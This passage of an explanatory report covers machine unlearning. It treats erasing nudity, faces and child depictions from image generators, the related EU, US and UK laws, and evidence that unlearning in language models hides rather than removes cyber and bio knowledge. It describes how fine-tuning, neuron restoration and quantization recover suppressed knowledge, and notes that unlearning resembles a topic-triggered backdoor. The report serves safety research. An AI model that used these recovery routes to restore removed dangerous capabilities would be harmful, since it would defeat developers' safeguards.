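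Existing methods fall short of this. Even the older model on which researchers have mostly tested them still generates some nudity after unlearning. Those tests also used text prompts. Methods such as UCE change how the model interprets a prompt, so they may protect less well when most of the information comes from a photograph.

The regulation's preamble lists material that remains lawful, which gives a rough idea of what would be lost by erasing nudity from a model. The list includes nude pictures that show no identifiable person, artistic nudes that aren't realistic, and medical uses such as anatomical simulations and mammograms. Adults may also consent to realistic intimate pictures of themselves. A model with no concept of nudity would be useless for nearly all of these.

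The preamble also mentions try-on applications, which show customers how clothes would look on them. These applications mostly don't need nudity, but a method like SalUn could still harm them because it also removes ordinary body parts. Tests on everyday objects and captions would not measure how much worse a model had become at drawing swimwear or anatomy.

Losing the ability to generate nudity still seems acceptable for a general-purpose image generator, because few of its users need it. The decision is harder for open-weight models, which artists and medical developers may want to adapt. They would have to teach the model what its developer removed, and if they can do that, someone who wants to make NCII can too.

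A company that hosts its model could keep a complete version for approved users, as Li and colleagues suggested for hazardous knowledge. Approval would be more complicated for intimate images than for chemistry, where a chemist can prove her credentials once. The person depicted, who may not be the user, has to consent to each picture. The service around the model would have to handle this consent, and the regulation's preamble says that a system intended to produce intimate images should come with a reliable way to collect and demonstrate it.

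### Erasing one person's face

A developer can instead try to make a model forget a particular person. *Generative Unlearning for Any Identity* (Seo et al., 2024) defined this task and introduced a method called GUIDE. GUIDE and its successors share a basic set-up, which involves a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN is an older type of image generator that turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture in a single pass.

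*LEGATO* (2026) describes the task for EG3D, a GAN that generates faces. The developer starts with one photograph of the person, $x_u$. A separate network, $E$, converts it into a latent code, from which the unlearned generator $G_u$ makes a new picture:

$$w_u = E(x_u), \qquad \hat{x}_u = R(G_u(w_u); c)$$

Here $c$ is the camera position and $R$ is a network that raises the picture's resolution. Training doesn't change $R$. The original generator would reproduce the person's face from $w_u$, whereas the unlearned one should produce someone else's face and still reproduce other people correctly. The researchers also test the method on other photographs of the same person, because the generator might have unlearned only one photograph.

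GUIDE replaces the person's face with an average face by redirecting the person's code, according to *SUGAR* (2025). Training compares the generator's internal features with those for the average face, and compares the finished pictures for general appearance and identity. *SUGAR* extends the task to many people and gives each one a different replacement face. A retain term keeps pictures of everyone else close to what the original generator produced.

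Forgetting one face without changing similar ones is difficult. Suppose a single number describes each face, and the original generator returns whatever number it receives. The average face is 0, a photograph of the person to be forgotten is 2.0, and a stranger who looks like her is 2.2. After unlearning with GUIDE's target, 2.0 should give 0, but 2.2 should still give 2.2. The output then has to change by 2.2 when the input changes by 0.2, which is 11 times as much as in the original generator.

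Neural networks tend to change their output gradually as the code changes, so the stranger's face may change too, or the forgotten person may stay partly recognisable. A replacement closer to the original face would require a smaller change, but it might still look like her. Real codes contain many numbers, which leaves more room between people, though each additional person to forget reduces that room.

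These experiments also differ from NCII because EG3D generates faces without bodies and isn't a diffusion model. In a diffusion model, a developer could apply a method like UCE to a person's name. That might protect celebrities, whose names the model associates with their faces, but it wouldn't protect people whose names the model hasn't learned.

### Why forgetting faces cannot protect everyone

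The method needs at least one photograph of each person it protects. A developer offering this protection widely would have to build a sensitive database of photographs of people who fear sexual abuse. People would keep requesting protection after the model's release, but the developer can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Even with unlimited computing power, a developer couldn't erase everyone's likeness from an image generator and keep it useful. A useful generator can produce almost any plausible face, and most plausible faces resemble somebody, so erasing everyone would leave the model unable to draw realistic faces.

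Many victims are private individuals whom the model never learned to depict. In The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*, Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament who helped lead work on the ban, gives a schoolgirl and a colleague as examples. Unlearning can't remove a particular schoolgirl's likeness if the model never learned it, but a user who has her photograph can supply that likeness.

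The EG3D experiments don't cover this case, even though they start with a photograph and end with a different face. They can change the face because the whole output has to pass through the latent code and the altered generator. An image editor is supposed to preserve whatever the user didn't ask it to change, which in NCII usually includes the face. The model can therefore keep the person recognisable without having learned who she is.

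An image editor could compare each uploaded face with a list of protected people, but that would be an input filter rather than unlearning, and it would protect only the people on the list. Erasing sexual content from the model is more useful here, because the model still has to generate the body even when the user uploads the face.

Identity unlearning therefore makes most sense for public figures and for models hosted by a company, because the company can process new requests and limit uploads. It seems a poor way to protect the general public.

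### Can erased concepts stay erased when users customise a model?

Many people fine-tune open-weight image models to add a style, an object or a face, but fine-tuning can also bring back an erased concept. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) attributes this partly to the harmless concepts left in the model. For example, a model retains the concept of skin after nudity is erased, which makes nudity easier to relearn.

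Meta-unlearning tries to use that connection to make relearning harder. It adds a second objective to an existing unlearning method, for how the model should behave if someone later fine-tunes it on the erased concept. That fine-tuning should also make the model lose the related harmless concepts that would have helped it relearn. Until then, the model should behave like an ordinary unlearned model. The researchers tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, a later model in the same family, and report that the experiments supported the approach.

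Unlike TAR, the similar defence for language models, meta-unlearning is meant to make the attack damage other abilities too.

Breaking the attacker's model is a limited deterrent, because the attacker can download a fresh copy and try again. Retraining can also trigger the damage regardless of its purpose. An art school that fine-tunes the model on life drawings could break it just as someone planning abuse would, because the training pictures may look alike and don't show whether their subjects consented.

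Meta-unlearning also isn't designed to stop users from adding a new face. That may not matter while the model can't produce nudity, but if the erasure fails, a user who has added a real person's face could make NCII of that person.

### The European Union's ban

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 to ban AI systems that make NCII or CSAM, subject to certain conditions. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover.

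The ban followed an outcry over Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, after users asked it to change or remove clothing in pictures of real people. The Journal also cites European Parliament figures that up to 95 percent of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornography and that 99 percent of deepfake pornography targets women. These figures are shares of deepfakes, not counts of people harmed, and the first is an upper estimate.

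The ban applies to providers, the companies that supply AI systems, when a system is intended to make the prohibited material. It also applies when such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and correct misuse.

The law therefore doesn't require providers to remove the ability from a model. The preamble says that the ban should not stop them from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. Its examples of safeguards include data cleaning and refusal training, which affect the model itself, and prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, which operate outside it. The list is open-ended, so a provider could presumably rely on unlearning even though it isn't mentioned.

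A provider would still have to show that unlearning worked. The preamble describes safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of generating it, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. Standard nudity tests provide some evidence, but they mostly use text prompts, so they reveal little about what happens when a user uploads somebody's photograph.

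The wording may give developers of open-weight models a reason to change the weights. If a model's only safeguard is a separate filter, users can switch the filter off with little technical work, and a regulator might well call that foreseeable. Restoring an erased concept takes retraining, which looks more like a significant modification. This is only one reading of the text. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027.

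In April, before legislators had settled the law's wording, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated systems, argued that developers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when other people misuse or jailbreak their systems. It was particularly concerned about open-source AI. The final law partly reflects this position, since reasonable safeguards can protect a provider that never intended the abuse. But those safeguards have to account for foreseeable jailbreaks. The provider must also take corrective measures after misuse comes to light, and these can depend on how it released the system.

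The ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Grok images helped to bring about the ban. They included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which summarizes reporting by Politico. The preamble excludes partly nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so pictures like these may be outside the ban. If a developer erased only nudity from a model, it could probably still make them.

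The ban also applies to deployers who use a system to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, although the Journal describes this part of the ban as covering anyone who uses the apps. Private individuals may still be breaking other laws, including criminal ones.

Enforcement started slowly. UA.News, citing the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, reports that nine of the EU's ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible on the day the ban took effect. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the authorities responsible for enforcing the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The Commission has asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps from spreading.

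Operators who sell a service for making non-consensual intimate imagery have no reason to remove that ability from their models. Unlearning could affect them only if they depend on a model that someone else edited before release, and even then they could try to retrain it or choose another model.

### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, under conditions that differ for adults and children. It covers realistic computer-generated images as well as real photographs, but it deals with publishing images rather than generating them.

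The act gave covered online platforms until May 2026 to set up a system for removal requests. After a valid request, they must take the image down within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. The act does not require AI developers to change their models or add safeguards against generating such images.

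To request removal of an image, the person depicted, or someone acting for them, has to state a good-faith belief that it was published without consent. This gives the platform information it could not get from the image. But someone has to find the image first, and by then others may have seen and saved it.

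## Can child sexual abuse material be unlearned without using any?

Possessing or generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so developers cannot collect a forget set of it or test directly whether a model has unlearned it.

According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, from the UK government's AISI, UK law prevented developers and child protection organisations from testing models directly, so most companies relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

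Some erasure methods, such as ESD and UCE, don't need a collection of pictures. But ESD has the model generate partly finished pictures of the concept during training, which in this case is uncomfortably close to the crime itself. UCE generates no pictures, but it mainly changes how the model processes words. The developer still couldn't test the result of either method.

### What developers can use instead

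Developers therefore work with lawful substitutes. They can erase a model's ability to depict adult nudity or its ability to depict children, or study how a model combines two harmless concepts.

| Substitute | What a developer can lawfully measure | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing adult nudity | How often the model still produces it | Whether the model could combine what is left with depictions of children |
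| Erasing children | How often the model still depicts a child in ordinary pictures | Whether those depictions could appear in sexual content |
| Testing a harmless pair of concepts | How easily the model combines the two | Whether the real pair combines as easily |

Complete erasure of either sexual content or children would be strong evidence of safety, because a model can't combine two concepts if it lacks one of them. Partial erasure is much harder to interpret. If a method removes 85 percent of adult nudity on a standard set of prompts, the reduction for CSAM could be larger or smaller, and nobody can check which.

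Nudity is also an imperfect substitute for sexual content, because a detector that counts exposed body parts covers only part of the "sexually explicit conduct" by which US law defines CSAM. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that such conduct is hard to define and therefore hard to filter.

### CSAM in the LAION-5B dataset

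In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported 3,226 entries of suspected CSAM in LAION-5B. This public dataset held links to almost six billion pictures, with their captions, and developers had used it to train Stable Diffusion 1.x. The researchers relied largely on software that compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of the entries.

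LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. With help from child protection organisations, it removed 2,236 links to suspected CSAM and published the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Removing the links did not change models already trained on the old version, or copies of it that other people had kept. The Stanford group recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

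The suspected entries made up less than one in a million of the dataset. That is probably an undercount, since fingerprints can match only images already identified. Even so, such a small share is unlikely to be the main source of a model's ability to produce CSAM. The images are still worth removing because they are illegal and each further use harms the real children in them again.

### Why deleting the images is not enough

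Deleting CSAM from the training data doesn't rule out concept fusion. A model could still combine what it learned from lawful pictures of children and from adult sexual content, much as the models in Kale, Portnoff and colleagues' experiment combined blonde hair and eyeglasses.

To prevent this, a developer has to remove at least one of the two concepts. Creţu and colleagues studied removing images of children, because "person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than sexually explicit conduct. They included paintings, digital art and partial views of the body as well as photographs, since a model could learn a child's shape from, for example, a sculpture.

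### Can software find every picture of a child?

Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 automated ways of finding children in two public datasets. CC3M contains captioned pictures of all kinds, and LAION-Face contains pictures with human faces. The researchers checked the software against labels that people had given to about 10,000 pictures from CC3M and 2,000 from LAION-Face. The table shows the method that found the most children with each type of information.

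| Dataset | Information used | Children found (%) | Other pictures wrongly flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | 58.8 | 5.9 |
| CC3M | Picture | 87.9 | 10.9 |
| CC3M | Both | 93.9 | 35.0 |
| LAION-Face | Caption | 67.5 | 7.0 |
| LAION-Face | Picture | 86.1 | 7.1 |
| LAION-Face | Both | 92.4 | 13.3 |

No method found every picture of a child, and finding more meant more false alarms. The best method for CC3M removed 27 percent of the dataset, but children appear in only about 7 percent of it, so most of the pictures it removed showed no child. It still missed an estimated 9,800 pictures of children. The researchers used the same method on LAION-Face because the best one was too slow and expensive, and about 519,000 pictures of children remained.

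Even a very good filter leaves many pictures of children in a dataset of commercial scale. If a dataset has a billion pictures and a tenth of them show children, a filter that misses 1 percent of those leaves a million, and one that misses 6.1 percent, like the best in the table, leaves 6.1 million.

A miss rate of 1 percent may be optimistic. Another research group reported finding 99 percent of children, but Creţu and colleagues note that the group left out drawings and other fictional depictions and tested only pictures that are easier to find, those whose captions contained words related to children.

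### Does filtering out children work?

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators on the filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1.x. They kept everything else the same, including the starting weights and the order of the examples. As a lawful stand-in for CSAM, they tried to generate a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses partly because they, like nudity, can change how recognisable people are and whether they look like children. Human raters judged whether each picture showed a child wearing glasses and estimated the child's age.

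The researchers measured safety by how long a misuser would need. Let $t_1$ be the time it takes to modify the model, $t_2$ the time to generate and check one picture, and $Q$ the number of attempts needed to succeed with some chosen probability. A defence holds against that misuser if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q \ge t_{\max}$$

where the developer sets $t_{\max}$, for example at 20 years. Users of a hosted model usually can't modify it, so $t_1$ is zero and $Q$ has to be enormous. If each picture took ten seconds, 20 years would allow about 63 million attempts. To keep the chance of any success below 95 percent over that time, fewer than about one attempt in 21 million could work.

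The filtered models fell far short of this standard. It took at most 12 prompts to produce an image of a child wearing glasses with high probability. If "high probability" means 95 percent, at least 22 percent of attempts succeeded. Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, reports that this was up to about 10 more prompts than unfiltered models required.

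The one clear effect of filtering was to make the children in the pictures look at least six years older. This might make some abuse harder, but the law protects everyone under 18. After further training, the filtered models took about as many prompts as the unfiltered ones, and the age difference shrank to two years. Further training could also reintroduce a concept even after perfect filtering. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to models whose weights stay private and none to open-weight models.

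These models were built on a much smaller scale than commercial ones. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be even less effective for larger models, because more images of children remain after filtering a larger dataset and larger models are better at combining concepts. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

Glasses are a less certain stand-in for sexual content. The filter may have missed some children wearing glasses, in which case the model could have learned the combination from those pictures. The blonde-hair experiment avoided this problem by excluding every picture that showed both concepts. Glasses are also a small addition to a picture, and sexual content may combine with depictions of children more or less easily than glasses do. The study is strong evidence that filtered models can still depict children, but weaker evidence about how readily they would produce CSAM.

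The classical goal of unlearning is to match a model retrained without the unwanted data, which is roughly what a filtered model is. An unlearning method that perfectly matched Creţu and colleagues' filtered models would therefore leave a model that could still draw a child wearing glasses within 12 prompts. To do better, the method would have to suppress the concept more thoroughly than filtering out the detected pictures did.

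### Can a trained model unlearn "child"?

*On the Limitations of Concept Unlearning as a Mitigation Strategy*, a Princeton University senior thesis from April 2026, tested this more directly by applying ESD, UCE and negative prompting to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1. In negative prompting, the user or the service lists what a picture should not contain, and the software steers away from it while generating. This isn't unlearning in the sense of changing the weights. The thesis compared each model before and after, using varied prompts and software that detects concepts in pictures.

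All these approaches removed safety-critical concepts such as "child" much less effectively than ordinary objects, and they did worse when the prompts were more detailed. The pattern held across the model versions, types of prompt and concepts tested. The thesis concludes that existing unlearning methods alone can't prevent models from depicting children.

This is a student's work, so it deserves less weight than a peer-reviewed study until someone replicates it. It also relies on automated detection, which Creţu and colleagues' results show can often misidentify children. Still, the finding is plausible. An object such as a church has a fairly small set of names and typical features, but childhood covers everyone from newborns to 17-year-olds, with no visible boundary at 18. A detailed prompt can also imply a child in many ways without using the word. Methods that edit the link between a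 word and a picture would probably struggle with this.

The filters in the filtering study miss some of the training pictures, while the unlearning in the thesis starts from a model that has learned from all of them. Neither result rules out a better method, but a developer currently has no demonstrated way to remove the concept of a child from a general image generator.

### What would a model without children cost?

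Even if the methods worked, many developers might not want a model that replaced every child with an adult. People use image generators for picture books, school materials, vaccination campaigns and family greeting cards, and such a model would be useless for all of them. It would also be useless to a paediatrician who wanted an illustration of a rash or a charity that wanted a poster about child safety.

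Filtering also makes models worse at drawing related concepts. Creţu and colleagues found that their filtered models had trouble drawing playgrounds. According to Koltermann, when asked for a mother, the unfiltered models often drew a woman with a baby, but the filtered ones left out the baby and made the woman look older. The filter also removed many pictures without children, which may have caused some of these problems.

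Removing all people from the training data would be more drastic. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier image generator whose developers did this and then couldn't get it to draw anyone. That protects against misuse through prompts, but few customers would accept a general-purpose product that can't draw people.

For most image generators, removing sexual content seems better than removing children, because far fewer people need sexual content than need pictures of children. The main weakness is that current erasure methods don't remove all of it. Removing children makes more sense for a model meant to produce adult content, and child safety organisations recommend removing images of children from datasets that contain adult content. A developer who can't fully remove either concept could reduce both, but the model would then lose useful abilities in both areas, and nobody could say how much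 safer it had become without testing it directly.

### The UK's plan for authorised testing

The UK has started to create a lawful way to run those tests. In November 2025 the government proposed allowing approved organisations to check whether models can generate CSAM. According to the announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, these testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to remove CSAM from the internet. The proposal became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received royal assent on 29 April 2026.

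Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the responsible government minister make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution for certain offences. These include making and possessing indecent images of children, and creating or sharing intimate images of adults without consent, so the regulations could also allow direct tests for NCII. The regulations may require testers to pay fees and meet conditions, and may make it a crime to break those conditions.

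This power came into force on 29 June 2026, but testers have no defence until the minister has made the regulations and authorised those testers. AISI says that it and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, will consult experts on the conditions, which should stop images from leaking, limit what testers may do and protect their wellbeing. AISI expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations.

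On a plain reading, the act would let an authorised organisation test a model before and after unlearning, but it doesn't seem to cover using CSAM as a forget set. It defines the permitted activities as testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted the technology for that purpose. The defence would also apply only to offences under UK law, so it would not protect a US company running the same test in the US.

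Direct tests could still help researchers elsewhere. An authorised organisation could test several models both directly and with lawful stand-ins, then publish only the scores. If models that did badly on the stand-ins also did badly on the direct tests, other researchers could use the stand-ins with more confidence. Otherwise, they would know to look for better stand-ins.

The act also makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool made or adapted for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. As of 25 August 2026, the official text showed this offence as not yet in force. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models to create CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers. The offence therefore gives developers of general-purpose models little direct reason to unlearn anything.

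Tests before release also have limits. AISI warns that offenders will keep trying to misuse models after release, especially open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers. A model that passes the tests might fail them after someone modifies it, so a useful testing programme would need to examine modified models too.

### The commitments promoted by Thorn

Thorn, a US non-profit that develops technology to protect children, launched voluntary principles in April 2024 with All Tech Is Human, another non-profit. By the first annual report, 11 companies had signed up, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The principles cover how companies develop models, release them, and respond to new risks afterwards.

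According to *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025), the companies committed to detecting CSAM in their training data, removing it and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities. They also committed to addressing the risk that a model could combine depictions of children with adult sexual content when both are in its image, video or audio training data. This doesn't require them to remove all depictions of children or all sexual content.

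The companies have handled this differently. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported using software to separate sexual content from depictions of children. It said its sexual-content detector was around 95 percent accurate and that estimating age was harder, which fits Creţu and colleagues' results. Mistral AI reported removing all nudity from its image data, though it had no image generator of its own. Google reported finding CSAM in 2025 in datasets it was preparing for training, and said it had passed the cases to the US reporting centre.

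Companies also promised to test whether their models can generate child sexual abuse material, but the law makes this difficult. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* includes a pledge to assess models for this ability "legally and safely", working with law enforcement where possible. Until authorised testing is available, most assessments will have to use substitutes.

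In December 2025, Thorn and AISI published a joint protocol with more detailed advice for developers and for websites that host models. Thorn says it covers everything from training to moderation. AISI encourages organisations to adopt it and says it also lists unsolved technical problems, including how to reliably detect CSAM in training data and model outputs.

It is difficult to tell how much these commitments have achieved. Thorn did not audit the companies' reports, and Mistral AI declined to disclose how well its filters work. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child safety recommendations without saying which measures they have adopted or how well they work. Companies could publish the share of known pictures of children that their filters miss, as her team did, without handling any illegal material.

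## Is the knowledge removed or only hidden?

Researchers can test language models for knowledge they were meant to unlearn much more freely than they can test image generators for CSAM. Most of the evidence on whether unlearning removes knowledge therefore comes from language models, mainly from tests on biology and cybersecurity. So far, it suggests that most methods leave much of the knowledge in the weights.

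### Why a low score can't settle the question

A multiple-choice score measures only which letter the model picks, so the same drop to 25 percent can have different causes. The model may have lost the facts, it may have learned to avoid certain letters (as Gu and colleagues found with NPO), or it may still work out the right answer internally but fail to give it.

Researchers also can't look up a fact in the weights of a large language model, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* instead studies unlearning in a two-layer network whose knowledge researchers can read directly from the weights.

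That evidence can prove suppression but not removal. If a supposedly forgotten fact comes back, and the model couldn't have got it elsewhere, it must have been in the weights all along. If the fact doesn't come back, it may be gone, or the test may have been too weak. Removal becomes more credible only as stronger tests fail to recover the knowledge.

Li and colleagues' classifier found almost no trace of the answers in an RMU model's activations, but this was a weak test of whether the knowledge had been removed. The activations reflect only what the model computes on a given input, so the classifier could miss information that the weights still encoded. Other researchers later got RMU models to give answers that unlearning had supposedly removed.

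Retraining is a stronger test because it changes the weights. However, if the retraining text contains the facts being tested, the model may simply be learning them again.

### Giving some of the facts back

In October 2024, Deeb and Roger published a test that avoids this problem. They split the facts the model was supposed to forget into two groups, so that nobody could work out the second from the first. They retrain the model on the first group, then test it on the second.

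Dates of historical events are a good example of independent facts, because knowing the year of an earthquake doesn't help a model work out the year of a peace treaty. Retraining the model on some dates teaches it to try to answer questions about dates. If it then gets the other dates right, it can't have learned them from the retraining text, so they must have survived unlearning. If unlearning removed them, the model will try to answer but get them wrong.

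Deeb and Roger applied the test to RMU, to gradient difference, and to a method that trains the model on wrong answers. For knowledge from the model's original training, accuracy on the second group returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger (2024) adds that no method came close to halving this accuracy, even at settings strong enough to start destroying the model. He concludes that current methods are much closer to refusal training than to removing information.

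The 88 percent figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes lucky guesses. If a model got 60 percent of four-choice questions right before unlearning, losing all its knowledge would still leave it with 25 percent from guessing, or 42 percent of its original accuracy. Recovering 88 percent of its original accuracy would bring it to 52.8 percent, which is 79 percent of its original accuracy above guessing. Even after this correction, most of the knowledge survived.

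The results also depended on when the model had learned the facts. One dataset consisted of invented birthdays, which the researchers taught the model shortly before unlearning them. Deeb and Roger warn that such tests may make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training. This is a reason to be cautious about the many experiments that use facts about made-up authors, including some that researchers cite as evidence about dangerous knowledge.

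One reader of Roger's essay objected that the test might be too strict. Removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a Harry Potter-shaped hole, and a few facts about the books could then let the model recover the rest. Roger replied that such a hole would give little assurance, since people misusing the model might exploit it too.

His reply addresses the practical worry but not whether the information is still there. The choice of facts helps more with that question, because a model might infer part of a story from its general shape, but not an arbitrary date. If the hole lets the model recover the right year, the hole itself must encode the year.

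A method could also pass the test without removing anything, if it made the model hard to retrain. One example, from the discussion under Roger's essay, is a model that recalls dangerous facts only when the prompt contains a password. If retraining couldn't get around the password, the test would wrongly suggest that the facts were gone. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of removal for a method like TAR, which trains a model to resist retraining, than for one that doesn't.

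Deeb and Roger left out the WMDP questions that test skill, so their results are about facts. Roger thinks the same approach could work for many skills, because writing a program, for example, requires knowing the syntax of a language. Nobody seems to have shown this for cyberattacks.

Roger doesn't think removal is impossible. One idea is to teach the model so many false facts about a subject that it can't distinguish them from the true ones. The simplest version failed in his experiments with Deeb, and even a working version might lead ordinary users to believe the false facts.

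### Inside 23 unlearned models

Deeb and Roger showed that knowledge survives unlearning, but they did not examine the models' internals. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked inside 23 publicly available models to find out how unlearning hides the knowledge. They did this work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, on models to which other people had applied unlearning using WMDP's cybersecurity material.

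They scored the 1,987 cyber questions in two ways. The usual way compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, and the other compares the probabilities of the answers themselves. For a question about the capital of France, the first method checks whether the model gives the highest probability to the letter next to "Paris", and the second checks whether it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Rome", "Madrid" or "Berlin".

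The news site Infobae reports that in 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning, even though the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal by the usual measure.

Some of the other nine models probably still had the knowledge too, so the count of 14 looks like an underestimate. In models unlearned with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, the correct answer ranked first only 32 to 47 percent of the time. When Shone and Dunlap cancelled a shift that unlearning had added to the activations on cyber questions, the share rose to 72 to 84 percent, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

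A model can also rank a correct answer first because of how the answer is worded. The best comparison would be a similar model that had never read any cybersecurity text. That model would probably score above 25 percent, particularly on questions that the original model got right partly because of the wording.

### Noise and late suppression

Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning lowers the score in two ways. The methods that do best on the standard test mostly use one of them, which is to add noise. After unlearning, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active when the model processes cybersecurity text, but stay weakly active on other text. Their output disrupts how the model calculates its answer without erasing the knowledge behind it.

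Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour. Here the trigger is the subject of the question, and it makes the model fail. This would explain how a method can bring the WMDP score close to guessing while leaving the MMLU score almost unchanged, because questions about history or law don't trigger the noise.

An earlier analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, described much the same thing in RMU, finding that it fills the model's running total, the residual stream, with noise. Some of the knowledge stayed inaccessible even after the noise was removed, so noise doesn't account for everything RMU does. That knowledge could still be hidden in some other way.

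With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model instead seems to calculate the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it in the last layers. ifeng.com reports that neurons in these models that were already active on all kinds of text become stronger, typically by a factor of 3 to 50, and by several hundred in TAR. Because these neurons respond to everything, the damage extends beyond cybersecurity, which fits the large MMLU losses in many experiments with these methods.

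In some models, a very small part of the network was responsible for suppressing answers after unlearning. Restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state brought the answers back, but restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* similarly explains why retraining is so effective. Most unlearning methods barely change the weights, so training can reconnect the existing structure more easily than it can build the capability again.

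### Would real removal score worse?

A method that truly removed dangerous knowledge might do worse on current tests than one that adds noise. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that pushes the model towards the name "John" both for a question about a password-cracking program and for one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove the first fact would also damage the second.

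Facts are also spread across many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the researchers had to switch off between 44 and 273 neurons before the model lost the fact. When they did this for the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges instead. Removing thousands of facts this way would switch off many neurons that other knowledge depends on.

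Shone and Dunlap suspect that a trained model may be unable to completely forget cybersecurity knowledge that the developer didn't list for removal. As Inc. Russia points out, their results don't prove that removal is impossible in every model. They studied particular public models and methods, not Anthropic's commercial systems.

They also didn't test whether any of the 23 models could help someone carry out an attack. Picking the right answer from four options is much easier than using it, so a model could be one of the 14 and still be of little use to an attacker.

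### How compression can undo unlearning

Developers often compress a model before release to save memory. One method, 4-bit quantization, rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values. Sadhu and colleagues, who introduced MANSU in May 2026, argue that this rounding can erase the changes made by unlearning.

They estimate that, in a model with 8 billion weights, gradient-based unlearning can change a typical weight by only about 0.0000022 without damaging other abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the narrowest gap between neighbouring values that weights are rounded to is about 0.00084, roughly 380 times as large. If the two nearest values are 0 and 0.00084, weights between 0 and 0.00042 round to 0, so a weight that unlearning raises from 0.0003 to 0.0003022 still rounds to 0.

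This argument is incomplete, because about one weight in 380 starts close enough to a rounding boundary for the change to push it across, and that weight then moves by the full 0.00084. If the weights are spread evenly between the possible values, the average change is the same before and after compression. Rounding therefore adds a lot of noise to the unlearning but doesn't necessarily cancel it.

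The results are mixed. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that compression could restore up to 83 percent of forgotten knowledge. Sadhu and colleagues write that knowledge returned with every gradient-based method they tested, with gains of 6 to 7 percentage points, but their results table doesn't support this. On Llama, the biology score for gradient ascent rose from 26.0 to 31.0 percent, recovering a tenth of what the model had lost. The score for SimNPO didn't change, and the score for NPO fell by two points.

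The effect was larger in some other cases. After unlearning with SimNPO, compression raised Qwen-3-8B's cyber score from 27.0 to 40.3 percent, restoring half of what unlearning had removed. Across two models, three subjects and six older methods, compression raised the score in 21 of 36 comparisons, but by five points or more in only four. Developers should therefore test the compressed version of a model, though compression may not undo the unlearning.

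Some unlearning methods survive compression because they have little effect to begin with. In a wider set of experiments, Sadhu and colleagues found that methods related to NPO lowered accuracy on the forget set by only 1.6 points on average.

### Does MANSU make forgetting permanent?

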